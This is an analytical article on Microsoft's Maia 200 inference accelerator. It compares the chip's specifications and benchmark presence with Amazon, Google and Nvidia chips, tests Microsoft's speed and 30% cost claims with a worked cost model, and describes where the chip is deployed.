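MLPerf is now a family of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, and companies choose whether to submit results. According to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, the accelerators in the April 2026 inference round, version 6.0, came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. Microsoft didn't submit Maia 200, but Google didn't submit its TPU v7 either, so Microsoft's absence is not a sign that its chip performs badly. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) names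 the same three chipmakers for the September round. A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, includes AI agent workloads. Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) announced Nvidia's first results on it in November, and there is no sign of a Maia entry there.

Maia lacks results like those Nvidia reported in the April round for DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia's systems produced 2.49 million tokens a second in the offline test, which has no delay limit; 1.56 million in the server test; and 0.25 million in the interactive test, which has the strictest limit. The Decoder reports that the offline result came from 288 GPUs, which works out at about 8,700 tokens a second for each.

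The delay limit may not explain all of the tenfold drop from offline to interactive, because Nvidia's figures come from several entries that may have used systems of different sizes. On another model, GPT-OSS-120B, Nvidia's server result was slightly higher than its offline one, which would be odd if the two systems were identical. Even so, a buyer can look up the model, test and speed for Nvidia's results, which nobody can do for Maia 200.

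GPT-OSS-120B would be a natural first test for Microsoft's chip. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters and openly available weights. In scaled FP4, those weights would take about 64 GB, so the model would fit on a single Maia 200 with plenty of room for KV caches.

InferenceX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, depends less on what chipmakers choose to submit. SemiAnalysis reruns its open-source tests as software improves, including one that imitates long sessions with a coding agent. But *About InferenceX* says the benchmark covers accelerators "available to the ML community", and outside developers have no evident way to rent a Maia 200. The SemiAnalysis report on the benchmark's second version compares Nvidia's chips with AMD's.

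SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test in which a program called TileRT ran GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, in FP8 on one server of Nvidia B200 GPUs. It reached up to 500 tokens a second for each user by compiling the whole decode process into one continuous kernel, which removes the pauses between kernels. Maia's semaphores and advance scheduling might suit the same technique well, but testing that would require access to the chip, which Microsoft controls for now.

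## Comparison with Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips

Maia 200 has not been independently benchmarked, so comparisons with other chips rely mostly on specifications. In January 2026 Microsoft compared it with Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPU v7 but not with any Nvidia chip, although Nvidia's GPUs handle most of Microsoft's inference.

The table below adds Nvidia's B300. The rivals' figures come from their makers wherever the makers publish them: AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and Nvidia's technical description of the B300. The arithmetic rates are for ordinary matrices. Some makers also quote higher rates for matrices with many zeros.

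| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, TFLOPS | 10,145 | 2,517 | None listed | 15,000 |
| FP8, TFLOPS | 5,072 | 2,517 | 4,614 | 5,000 |
| BF16, TFLOPS | 1,268 | 671 | 2,307 | About 2,500 |
| Memory | 216 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 2.8 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
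| Maximum power | 750 W | None listed | About 1,000 W | 1,400 W |

Nvidia's description doesn't include a BF16 rate for the B300, so the figure here is for the previous model, the B200, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* rates the two chips equal in BF16. SemiAnalysis also rates one version of the B300 below Nvidia's headline numbers, at 13,500 TFLOPS in FP4 and 268 GB of usable memory. xpu.pub estimated the power figure for TPU v7 from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 megawatts.

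Microsoft's comparison table, which Shrout reproduces in the sponsored Signal65 report, mostly agrees with these figures. It gives a range of 2.2 to 2.56 TB/s for Trainium3's links, apparently because AWS gives the lower figure on another page. It also lists 4,614 TFLOPS for TPU v7 in FP4, the same as in FP8. Google lists no FP4 rate, but assuming the two rates are equal is reasonable, since a chip without FP4 circuits can widen 4-bit numbers to 8 bits before multiplying them.

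The table is less fair in the rows for SRAM and for the largest group of connected chips, where it shows "n/a" for both rivals. AWS lists 256 MiB (268 MB) of SRAM for Trainium3, almost the same as Maia's 272 MB. Google connects up to 9,216 TPUs in one group, 50% more than Maia's 6,144.

### The two speed claims

Microsoft said Maia 200 had three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium3. The two companies' own figures put it at about four times, with 10,145 teraflops for Maia 200 and 2,517 for Trainium3. Shrout also writes "4x".

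Neither Guthrie nor Shrout explains the difference. Maia's rate is 303% higher than Trainium3's, so someone may have mistakenly changed "three times higher" to "three times the performance". Microsoft may also have been cautious in making claims about a rival's chip. It seems less likely that Microsoft used a different figure for Trainium3, because that figure would have to be about 3,400 TFLOPS, and AWS lists no such rate in any format.

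Maia 200 multiplies FP4 numbers four times as fast as Amazon's Trainium3, but FP8 numbers only twice as fast. The lead is larger in FP4 because Maia 200 runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while Trainium3 runs no faster. Trainium3 can store numbers in FP4, but this only saves memory.

The claim about TPU v7 is correct, but the margin is small. Maia's peak of 5,072 TFLOPS in FP8, calculated at a clock speed of about 2.15 GHz, is 10% higher than Google's 4,614. Microsoft's engineers ran their published matrix tests at 2 GHz, which lowers the peak to about 4,700 TFLOPS and the lead to 2%. There are no public figures for the clock speed Microsoft uses in its data centers or for how close either chip stays to its peak under a steady load.

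### How the choice of measure decides the winner

Maia 200's largest advantage over the two chips Microsoft chose for comparison is in FP4 arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 is 82% faster than Maia 200 in BF16 and has 5% more memory bandwidth, which often limits decode speed.

The table compares the chips on the hypothetical model from the roofline calculation, which has 120 billion weights in FP4 and a context of 8,000 tokens per user. The calculations use each chip's peak rates, and for TPU v7 they use the FP8 rate for FP4 arithmetic. The prompt times include only the time for arithmetic on the weights.

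| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of one 8,000-token prompt, FP4 arithmetic | 0.19 s | 0.76 s | 0.42 s | 0.13 s |
| The same prompt, FP8 arithmetic | 0.38 s | 0.76 s | 0.42 s | 0.38 s |
| The same prompt, BF16 arithmetic | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | 0.83 s | 0.77 s |
| Users that fit in memory during decode | 121 | 65 | 103 | 178 |
| Decode, tokens per second for the whole chip | 3,940 | 2,220 | 3,960 | 4,950 |

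In prefill, Maia 200 is more than twice as fast as TPU v7 if the model can use FP4 throughout, but only a little over half as fast if it needs BF16. In decode the two chips are equally fast, because Maia has room for more users but the TPU reads its memory faster. Maia is 4 times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4 prefill and 1.8 times as fast in decode. Most of the decode lead comes from having 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, and the rest from having more room for caches.

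The B300 is almost 50% faster than Maia 200 in FP4 prefill and 25% faster in decode, and matches it in FP8, but it uses up to 1,400 W. Per watt of maximum power, Maia 200 has 26% more FP4 throughput than the B300, almost twice as much FP8 throughput and 63% more memory bandwidth. These ratios are rough, because Microsoft and Nvidia may count different parts in their power figures, and a chip may draw much less than its maximum during decode.

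The comparison also depends on what counts as one chip. A B300 has two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, while Maia 200 has one. Each B300 die provides 7,500 TFLOPS in FP4, compared with Maia's 10,145, although Maia benefits from a newer manufacturing process. TPU v7 also has two computing dies, and each appears to programs as a separate device with its own 96 GB of memory. Price would matter more to a buyer than the number of dies, but Microsoft doesn't sell Maia 200.

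### What chip specifications leave out

The companies group their chips into systems of very different sizes to run large models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) describes systems of up to 144 Trainium3 chips, which together provide 362 PFLOPS in FP8 and 706 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A Maia rack has 48 chips, which provide 243 PFLOPS and 336 TB/s. Amazon's largest system has 1.5 times the FP8 throughput of a Maia rack and twice the memory bandwidth, although each of its chips is much weaker.

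Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has about 1,080 PFLOPS in FP4, compared with 487 for a 48-chip Maia rack. These totals don't show which system is better value, since 144 chips or 72 large GPUs will usually cost more than 48 Maia chips. The difference in size matters for models that need more than 48 chips, because Maia's connections are much slower between racks than within them.

Link bandwidth is also hard to compare. Maia 200 has the highest total in the table, but most of it goes to the other chips on its tray, leaving 400 GB/s for sending data to the rest of the rack. A B300 can send at 900 GB/s to any of the other 71 GPUs in its rack, so Nvidia's links are more than twice as fast for an exchange across a whole rack, even though their total bandwidth is a third lower.

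Each TPU v7 chip connects directly to its neighbors, without switches of this kind, in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Messages to distant chips pass through others on the way. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that a message in a group of 1,024 chips may need 16 hops from chip to chip. This layout works well when chips exchange data mainly with their neighbors, as they often do in training, but it is slower for the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models.

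Software determines how much of a chip's speed a model can use. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, October 2026) praised Amazon's progress but called its software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". It added that Trainium has long been better suited to inference than to research training. Model designs change more slowly in inference, so the software has fewer different operations to support.

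Peak rates can mislead, and the best evidence comes from tests of Trainium3, which has the lowest figure in every arithmetic and memory row above. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed recorded sessions with coding agents on several accelerators and compared the work done per dollar of total cost at different response speeds. Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin at all of those speeds. It even beat the GB300, the rack version of the B300, whose FP4 peak is six times that of Trainium3.

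Low cost explains part of this result, but the team also credits the chip's design. In their small-scale tests, Trainium3 reached its peak memory bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data, which they say Nvidia's GPUs can't do. In Microsoft's matrix tests, Maia 200 reached little more than half its peak bandwidth when memory limited performance. Because the two sets of tests measured different tasks, they don't show that Trainium3 is more efficient. They do show why the ratio of the chips' peak bandwidths, 7 TB/s for Maia 200 to 4.9 TB/s for Trainium3, may not carry over to real work.

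Amazon's engineers helped Chen and colleagues understand Trainium3 and validate the experiments, which could have improved its results. The team also found that its time to first token could be improved. Their list of accelerators doesn't include Maia 200, so nobody outside Microsoft can say whether its higher peak performance would have put it ahead.

### How much accuracy FP4 costs

Maia's biggest lead is in FP4, which is useful only if models remain accurate at that precision. The published accuracy results come mostly from companies that sell FP4 hardware, and they are mixed.

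Nvidia makes the most optimistic claim, reporting that its NVFP4 format is often within about 1% of FP8's accuracy. It doesn't break this figure down by model or task. Even a small average loss can matter, because a model whose test score falls from 95% to 94% makes 20% more mistakes.

Nvidia's result also doesn't apply directly to Maia 200, which uses a different format. Each group in Maia's format contains twice as many numbers as a group in NVFP4, and its shared scaling factor must be a power of two. NVFP4's scaling factors can also take many values between powers of two, and Nvidia adds a second factor for the whole matrix.

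With a factor of 1/128, the three weights from the earlier example, 0.045, 0.010 and 0.001, had errors of about 4%, 17% and 100%. A format with a finer choice of factors could use about 0.0075, which makes the largest weight exactly 6, the highest value FP4 can represent. The errors are then about 0%, 13% and 100%. The smallest weight still rounds to zero, but smaller groups make this less common because fewer weights share a factor with a large one. Smaller groups take slightly more memory, at 4.5 bits per number instead of 4.25.

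Maia 200's FP4 rate is more directly comparable with Trainium3's than with the B300's. Trainium3 uses the same open standard as Maia 200, while the B300 uses a format that should lose less accuracy.

Amazon is now more critical of existing 4-bit formats, though it is also promoting a replacement. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, December 2026) presents a method of storing numbers for Amazon's next chip that reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. The method chooses the codes for up to 256 numbers together instead of rounding each number separately. Current 4-bit formats deliver only about three bits of effective precision, according to *AWS présente Trainium4* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of the post.

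If Amazon measures effective precision in the usual way, the missing bit is a serious loss. For numbers that follow a bell curve, each additional bit of ideal coding cuts the average squared error by a factor of four, so a format with three effective bits would have about four times the error of a perfect 4-bit one. This error is in the stored numbers, and a model can tolerate much of it, so it doesn't contradict Nvidia's claim that answers are nearly as good as in FP8.

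Gupta and Mugazambi also write that Google's newer chips maintain accuracy for large models in FP4, but they give no figure. Microsoft hasn't published accuracy results for Maia 200 either. The chip's mixed mode seems to run at the FP8 rate. If so, for a model that needs that mode to stay accurate, Maia's arithmetic is twice as fast as Trainium3's instead of four times, and 1.1 times as fast as TPU v7's instead of 2.2 times.

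### Newer chips from the three rivals

All three companies have announced faster chips since the start of 2026:

| Chip | Announcement | Peak FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin R200 | January 2026 | 35 PFLOPS | 22 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 22 April 2026 | 12.6 PFLOPS | 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | 22 April 2026 | 10.1 PFLOPS | 8.6 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i Max | 9 November 2026 | About 20 PFLOPS | About 17 TB/s |
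| Amazon Trainium4 | Targets updated December 2026 | About 25 PFLOPS | About 25 TB/s |
| *Maia 200, for comparison* | *26 January 2026* | *10.1 PFLOPS* | *7 TB/s* |

**Nvidia.** TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* dates Vera Rubin's launch to January 2026, the same month as Maia 200's. The figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, which describes the FP4 rate as a training rate. Vera Rubin has more than three times Maia 200's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth. Its newer generation of memory, HBM4, accounts for much of the gap in decode. By late November, Vera Rubin was running well enough to be included in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

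Google split its eighth TPU generation into TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. TPU 8i is the natural comparison for Maia 200. It matches Maia's peak FP4 performance and has a third more memory, 23% more memory bandwidth and 41% more SRAM. Its network is also more like Maia's than Google's older grid network was. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a fully connected group, and up to 36 groups make a system in which no message needs more than seven hops. NAND Research gives TPU 8i's link bandwidth as 19.2 terabits a second, or 2.4 TB/s, which is twice that of TPU v7 and not far below Maia's 2.8 TB/s.

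Google planned to make both chips generally available later in 2026, according to C# Corner's *Google Cloud Unveils 8th-Gen TPUs*. In November, Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) announced two more. TPU 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of TPU 8i, according to Radar Digital's *Google launches TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max for artificial intelligence* (2026). It achieves this by putting two chips in one package.

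**Amazon** is targeting the second half of 2027 for Trainium4, with ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). The table applies these multiples to Trainium3's published figures. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that a year earlier, Amazon had aimed for six times the performance and four times the bandwidth. Amazon also plans to closely connect up to 1,152 of the chips.

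Amazon announced its other new chip, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). It takes a different approach to decode. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as built around SRAM to generate text with very little delay.

智东西 reports a speed of 2,200 tokens a second for Amazon's Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion weights for each token. In FP4, those weights occupy 27.5 GB. If one user gets the full speed and each pass through the model yields one token, the system has to read about 60 TB of weights every second. That would take the combined memory bandwidth of nine Maia 200s and leave no time for the chips to communicate. Maia 200 keeps its weights in HBM, so it isn't well suited to such speeds.

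### Which claims still hold

Microsoft's claim about Trainium3 still holds, and Maia's FP4 lead is larger than Microsoft claimed. The claim should remain relevant until Trainium4 arrives, since Trainium3 is still the chip Amazon is deploying and testing at scale. But Trainium3 has beaten chips with much higher peak FP4 rates on cost.

Microsoft's claim about Google also remains true as worded, because it named the seventh-generation TPU, but it probably doesn't extend to the eighth. Google says TPU 8t runs FP4 at twice its previous rate per multiplication unit, which suggests an FP8 peak of about 6.3 PFLOPS, 24% above Maia 200. The same reasoning gives about 5 PFLOPS for TPU 8i, which would match Maia 200. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 exaflops in FP8 for 1,152 chips, which would be 10 PFLOPS each. Google's own table gives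 almost the same rate for FP4, so heise online may have mislabelled an FP4 figure as FP8.

Guthrie also called Maia 200 "the most performant, first-party silicon from any hyperscaler", that is, the highest-performing chip that any cloud company has designed for itself. In January this was defensible for FP4 and FP8 arithmetic, but Google's TPU v7 was ahead in BF16 and memory bandwidth. The claim stopped being true for FP4 on 22 April, when Google presented TPU 8t, which has higher FP4 performance by announced specifications.

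## The claim of 30% better performance per dollar

The chip specifications compared so far leave out price. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar, but its executives have worded this in several ways that don't all mean the same thing.

In January 2026, Guthrie's announcement and Dighe and Levin's engineering post claimed 30% better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet". The same day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the baseline only as "current systems" in a post on X, which appears in The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure* (2026). Guthrie made a much stronger claim in a promotional video, saying that Maia is "30 percent cheaper than any other AI silicon on the market today". Briefly's *Microsoft looks to drive down AI infra costs with Maia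 200*, a digest of a report in The Register, includes the quotation.

Nadella then repeated the claim to investors on three earnings calls. In January, according to Microsoft's transcript (2026), he claimed "over 30% improved TCO, compared to the latest generation hardware in our fleet". TCO, or total cost of ownership, is the cost of buying hardware and running it throughout its life. In April, according to Microsoft's next transcript (2026), he claimed "over 30% improved tokens per dollar, compared to the latest silicon in our fleet". In July, according to Microsoft's transcript (2026), he went back to claiming 30% better performance per dollar.

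| Date | Speaker | Claim | Compared with | Cost of the same work, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Guthrie, Dighe and Levin | 30% better performance per dollar | Latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet | 23% lower |
| 26 January | Nadella, on X | 30% better performance per dollar | "Current systems" | 23% lower |
| January | Guthrie, in a video | 30% cheaper | Any other AI chip on the market | 30% lower |
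| 28 January | Nadella, to investors | Over 30% improved TCO | Latest hardware in the fleet | Over 30% lower |
| 29 April | Nadella, to investors | Over 30% more tokens per dollar | Latest chips in the fleet | Over 23% lower |
| 29 July | Nadella, to investors | 30% better performance per dollar | Latest hardware in the fleet | 23% lower |

The last column differs because "30% more per dollar" and "30% cheaper" are different claims. Getting 30% more tokens per dollar makes each token about 23% cheaper. For each token to be 30% cheaper, a dollar would have to buy about 1.43 times as many (1/0.7). On work that used to cost $1 billion, 30% more tokens per dollar saves about $231 million, while a 30% lower price per token saves $300 million.

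All six statements probably come from one internal comparison, and the speakers probably treated the two forms as equivalent. The 23% saving is the safer reading because the engineers' post and most of the later statements use the performance-per-dollar form.

Guthrie's video remark is much harder to defend. It may refer only to the price of the chip, and a cheap chip can produce expensive tokens if it is slow. It also compares Maia 200 with Amazon's and Google's chips, and Microsoft has no obvious way of knowing those companies' internal costs. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Amazon's Trainium3 did more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, so a 30% lead over Microsoft's own GPUs wouldn't necessarily put Maia 200 ahead of Trainium3. Nadella used the narrower baseline on all three calls.

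### Which hardware Microsoft probably meant

Press reports disagreed about the baseline. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI chip claims performance lead over Amazon and Google* kept Microsoft's meaning, the current-generation chips in Microsoft's own data centers. 3DTested's *Microsoft introduces newest in-house AI chip* took the baseline to be Maia 100, while All About Circuits wrote "Microsoft's prior-generation AI silicon". Chambers wrote "previous models" in *Microsoft debuts Maia 200, its most powerful and efficient AI chip*. ITPro's headline turned the claim into a comparison with Amazon and Google.

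Maia 100 is unlikely to be the baseline. Microsoft announced it in 2023 and has bought newer GPUs since, so it was not the latest hardware in the fleet. A 30% gain over a chip that old would also be a poor result.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, is a better guess. On the January call, Nadella described a fleet of Nvidia, AMD and Maia chips, and Nvidia's GPUs do most of Microsoft's inference. In July, Nadella said Microsoft would be among the first cloud providers to deploy Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's Helios systems, which suggests that neither was yet part of the regular fleet. Once they are, "the latest-generation hardware in our fleet" will refer to much faster systems, and Microsoft will need a new measurement to keep making the claim.

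Software updates can also change the GPU performance against which Maia is compared. In January, Nadella reported a 50% increase in throughput for one of Microsoft's largest workloads, the OpenAI models behind its Copilots. If Microsoft had made its comparison before that improvement, and only the GPUs had benefited, Maia's 30% lead would have become a 13% deficit. In July, Nadella said that throughput for Copilot workloads had quadrupled since the start of the year, though that figure may include gains from Maia. Maia and the GPUs are unlikely to have improved at exactly the same rate, so an unchanged 30% in July looks more like a repeat of the January figure than a new result.

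### What goes into the cost of a token

The basic calculation is simple:

cost per token = yearly cost of one accelerator ÷ tokens it produces in a year

The yearly output is the speed while busy, multiplied by utilization (the share of the time that the chip is doing useful work) and by the number of seconds in a year. The costs are harder to pin down:

- A purchased chip has a price, which includes the supplier's profit. An in-house chip has a manufacturing cost plus a share of the cost of designing it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all trying to undercut the price of Nvidia's GPUs, because inference is a continuous expense while training is occasional.
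- The owner spreads the purchase over the chip's lifetime. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in January that such assets depreciate over six years. Andrew Wall, who runs the Maia program, told Techzine to expect a useful life of four or five years for Maia 200.
- Electricity and cooling depend on the chip's power draw, which is much lower for Maia 200 than for Nvidia's B300. Dighe and Levin write that Maia 200 works in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled data centers, so Microsoft can install it in older buildings without rebuilding their cooling systems.
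- Each accelerator also needs a share of a server, a network and a building. Maia 200 saves money here by having its network controllers on the die and by using ordinary Ethernet switches.

Utilization affects all of these, because an idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. Nadella told investors in January that Microsoft's key metric was "tokens per watt per dollar", which it improves by raising utilization and lowering total cost of ownership. Guthrie also credited Microsoft's control of chip, software and data center with "higher utilization".

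### A worked example

Suppose a company can either buy a GPU for $40,000 or have its own chip made. Both cost $10,000 to manufacture, so $30,000 of the GPU's price is the supplier's margin. Each needs $15,000 worth of server and network equipment and lasts five years. Each draws 1.8 kW, including its share of the server's power, and cooling adds 20% to that. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The building costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. These are illustrative round numbers, not Microsoft's costs, and they leave out interest.

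| Yearly cost | Purchased GPU | In-house chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Server and network | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Electricity, including cooling | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Building | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Staff and repairs | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $14,900 | $8,900 |

Now suppose that the GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second when busy, the in-house chip produces 1,550, and both are busy 60% of the time. A million tokens then cost $0.39 on the GPU and $0.30 on the in-house chip, so the in-house chip delivers 30% more tokens per dollar.

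In this example, the in-house chip is 22% slower and no more efficient in any other way. Its whole advantage comes from avoiding the supplier's margin. If the company could buy the GPU at manufacturing cost, the GPU would deliver 29% more performance per dollar. So Microsoft's claim could be true even if Maia 200 is not a better design than the hardware it replaces.

The lead is also sensitive to the assumptions. This table changes one thing at a time:

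| Change | GPU, cost per million tokens | In-house chip, cost per million tokens | In-house lead in tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.39 | $0.30 | 30% |
| In-house chip busy 45% of the time | $0.39 | $0.40 | −3% |
| In-house chip busy 75% of the time | $0.39 | $0.24 | 62% |
| GPU price falls to $25,000 | $0.31 | $0.30 | 4% |
| In-house chip lasts 4 years, GPU lasts 6 | $0.35 | $0.35 | 0% |
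| $1 billion design cost, spread over 100,000 chips | $0.39 | $0.37 | 6% |
| In-house chip and its server draw half the power | $0.39 | $0.25 | 55% |

The comparison depends most on utilization. The in-house chip loses its lead if it is busy less than 46% of the time while the GPU is busy 60% of the time. The greater risk is that Maia chips will sit idle until their software is ready, while a new model runs on GPUs. Weak overall demand is unlikely to be the problem, since Hood said in April that customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft had. She also said that customers had contracted for many of Microsoft's GPUs for most of their useful life, so those GPUs earn money even if the customer doesn't use them. Maia 200 depends much more on Microsoft finding suitable work for it.

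Techzine explains that most Azure customers choose an application or a model, and Microsoft decides what hardware to run it on. Microsoft could therefore give Maia a steady load and leave the peaks to GPUs. That would raise Maia's utilization and lower the GPUs', so a comparison of the two chips could show a larger saving than Microsoft gets across its whole fleet.

The supplier's margin matters nearly as much. Cutting the GPU's price from $40,000 to about $23,000 would eliminate the in-house chip's lead, and the supplier would still keep 56% of the lower price as gross profit. Even if a company never deploys many of its own chips, they may help it negotiate such a discount, but the discount would shrink the advantage it can claim for them.

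The design cost per chip depends on volume. If the same $1 billion were spread over a million chips instead of 100,000, it would reduce the lead only from 30% to 27%. Rising memory prices, which Hood warned in January would increase Microsoft's capital spending, could also reduce the lead. If they added $5,000 to the cost of making each chip and the GPU's supplier absorbed the increase, the in-house chip's lead would fall to 17%.

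### What Microsoft gave up to reach the figure

Dighe discussed the claim in an interview with Semi Doped, whose notes describe it as a figure for inference price-performance. According to the notes, Dighe said Maia would look very different if Microsoft had pursued peak performance or tried to cover training too. For example, it would have used more power. The designers ruled out those options early.

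This choice probably helps with cost, partly because a chip that draws less power is cheaper to cool. It also makes the 30% a narrower claim, since GPUs in the same fleet can train models as well as run them. A company that needs both might reasonably pay more for a GPU that can switch between them. The notes also list a discussion of why custom chips aren't "just a margin play", so Dighe seems to reject the idea that the saving comes only from cutting out a supplier.

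Wall told Techzine that Maia 200 is also a compromise between a GPU, which can run almost any parallel program, and highly specialized chips such as those of Cerebras and Groq. It speeds up the operations Microsoft is sure it will need and keeps some general-purpose capability for the rest. Techzine calls this risky because the chip doesn't compete with GPUs in training and isn't as efficient as it could be for current language models.

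The compromise is partly a way to protect the chip's working life. Techzine puts the time from first design to deployment at 18 to 36 months, so a chip that is used for five years may have to run models released up to eight years after design begins. Wall's estimate of four or five years depends on this flexibility being enough. Techzine was not so sure, given how quickly AI hardware is changing. In the example above, if the in-house chip and its server lasted three years instead of five, while the GPU and its server still lasted five, the 30% lead would become a 6% deficit.

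### What Microsoft hasn't disclosed

Microsoft's posts and its remarks on the three calls leave out most of what an outsider would need to check the claim:

- They don't identify the baseline hardware or what Microsoft paid for it. A large buyer's price may be far below the list price.
- They don't name the model. A mixture-of-experts model with long prompts uses a chip very differently from a small dense model.
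- They don't give the number format. If Maia 200 ran in FP4 and the GPU in FP8, much of the gain could come from the format, which many recent GPUs also support.
- They don't set a delay target, although in the earlier roofline example the same chip's output varied more than twofold with the delay that users would accept.
- They don't state the utilization or the lifetime, or whether the 30% comes from production services or from a calculation.
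- They don't say whether the cost includes developing the chip and its software. Leaving development out makes sense when Microsoft is deciding whether to make one more chip, since that money is already spent, but not when it is judging whether the program was worth starting.

On the January call, J.P. Morgan analyst Mark Murphy asked Hood whether Maia 200 would help Microsoft's gross margin by lowering inference costs. Nadella answered instead. He gave no figure but said Microsoft wanted its fleet to have "access to the best TCO" from any supplier.

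Microsoft's accounts don't show whether the claim is true either. Microsoft Cloud's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from 67% to 66% and then 65% over the three quarters that Microsoft reported on these calls. Hood attributed the decline mainly to AI investment and, in July, to a shift in sales toward Azure. Maia 200 could still be saving money, because savings from a new chip that handles a small share of the work would hardly affect the margin of a business with more than $50 billion in quarterly revenue.

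### Maia 300 and tokens per megawatt

For Maia 300, the successor that Borkar and Dighe introduced in October 2026, Microsoft led with power efficiency instead of performance per dollar. It estimates that the chip can process 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which Deutscher takes to mean Nvidia's. This estimate compares Maia with the wider market instead of Microsoft's fleet. In July, Nadella gave a separate figure of 40% better performance per watt when Microsoft's own MAI models run on Maia 200, but he didn't give a baseline.

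InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners questioned the Maia 300 claim. The measure warrants caution because "leading GPU-based systems" could mean Blackwell or the much faster Vera Rubin. It also depends on the delay target as much as cost does, because a chip that serves more users at once produces more tokens from roughly the same power.

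The comparison also depends on which equipment the megawatt covers. For example, if a GPU draws 1,400 W and a rival chip does the same work on 1,000 W, the rival does 40% more work per watt. If each also needs 600 W for its share of the server, network and cooling, the totals are 2,000 W and 1,600 W, and the advantage falls to 25%.

Even if the 40% figure is true, the improvement might save little money. In the cost example, electricity and the building make up 19% of the GPU's yearly cost. Producing 40% more tokens per megawatt would cut those two costs by 29% per token, but the total cost per token by only about 6%. The improvement is worth far more at a site that can't get more electricity, because Microsoft could produce 40% more tokens there from the same supply if it could afford the chips.

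## Where Maia 200 runs and who uses it

Microsoft was running Maia 200 in one region, in Iowa, when it announced the chip in January 2026. By October it was deploying the chip in the United States, Europe and Australia, and using it for Copilot. Microsoft hasn't published how many chips it has installed, and outside customers still have no public way to rent one.

### The deployment record

Most of what is known about the rollout comes from Microsoft's announcements and its quarterly calls with investors:

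| Date in 2026 | What Microsoft said about Maia 200 |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Deployed in the US Central region, near Des Moines, Iowa. US West 3, near Phoenix, Arizona, comes next |
| 28 January | "Brought online" that week |
| 29 April | Live in the Iowa and Arizona data centers |
| 29 July | "Continues to scale", and supports OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own MAI models |
| 12 October | Deployment under way in the United States, Europe and Australia, with Copilot in production |
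| Late October | Part of a fleet that also includes Nvidia and AMD chips |

The last row comes from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call. The summary also reports that Microsoft had received its first Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs.

Some outside accounts described a wider rollout than Microsoft had announced. DeMichillie (2026), in *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs*, wrote on 5 February that Microsoft was deploying the chip in "a handful" of US regions. By then Microsoft had named only two, and deployment in one of them was still to come.

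The October statement is Microsoft's vaguest. Times of Oman's report of the announcement names only one country outside the US, Australia, and no cities or data center regions. "Being deployed" could also describe racks that aren't yet doing any work. Even small sites abroad would be useful, because chips in Iowa can't serve some foreign customers who need their data to stay in their own country or region.

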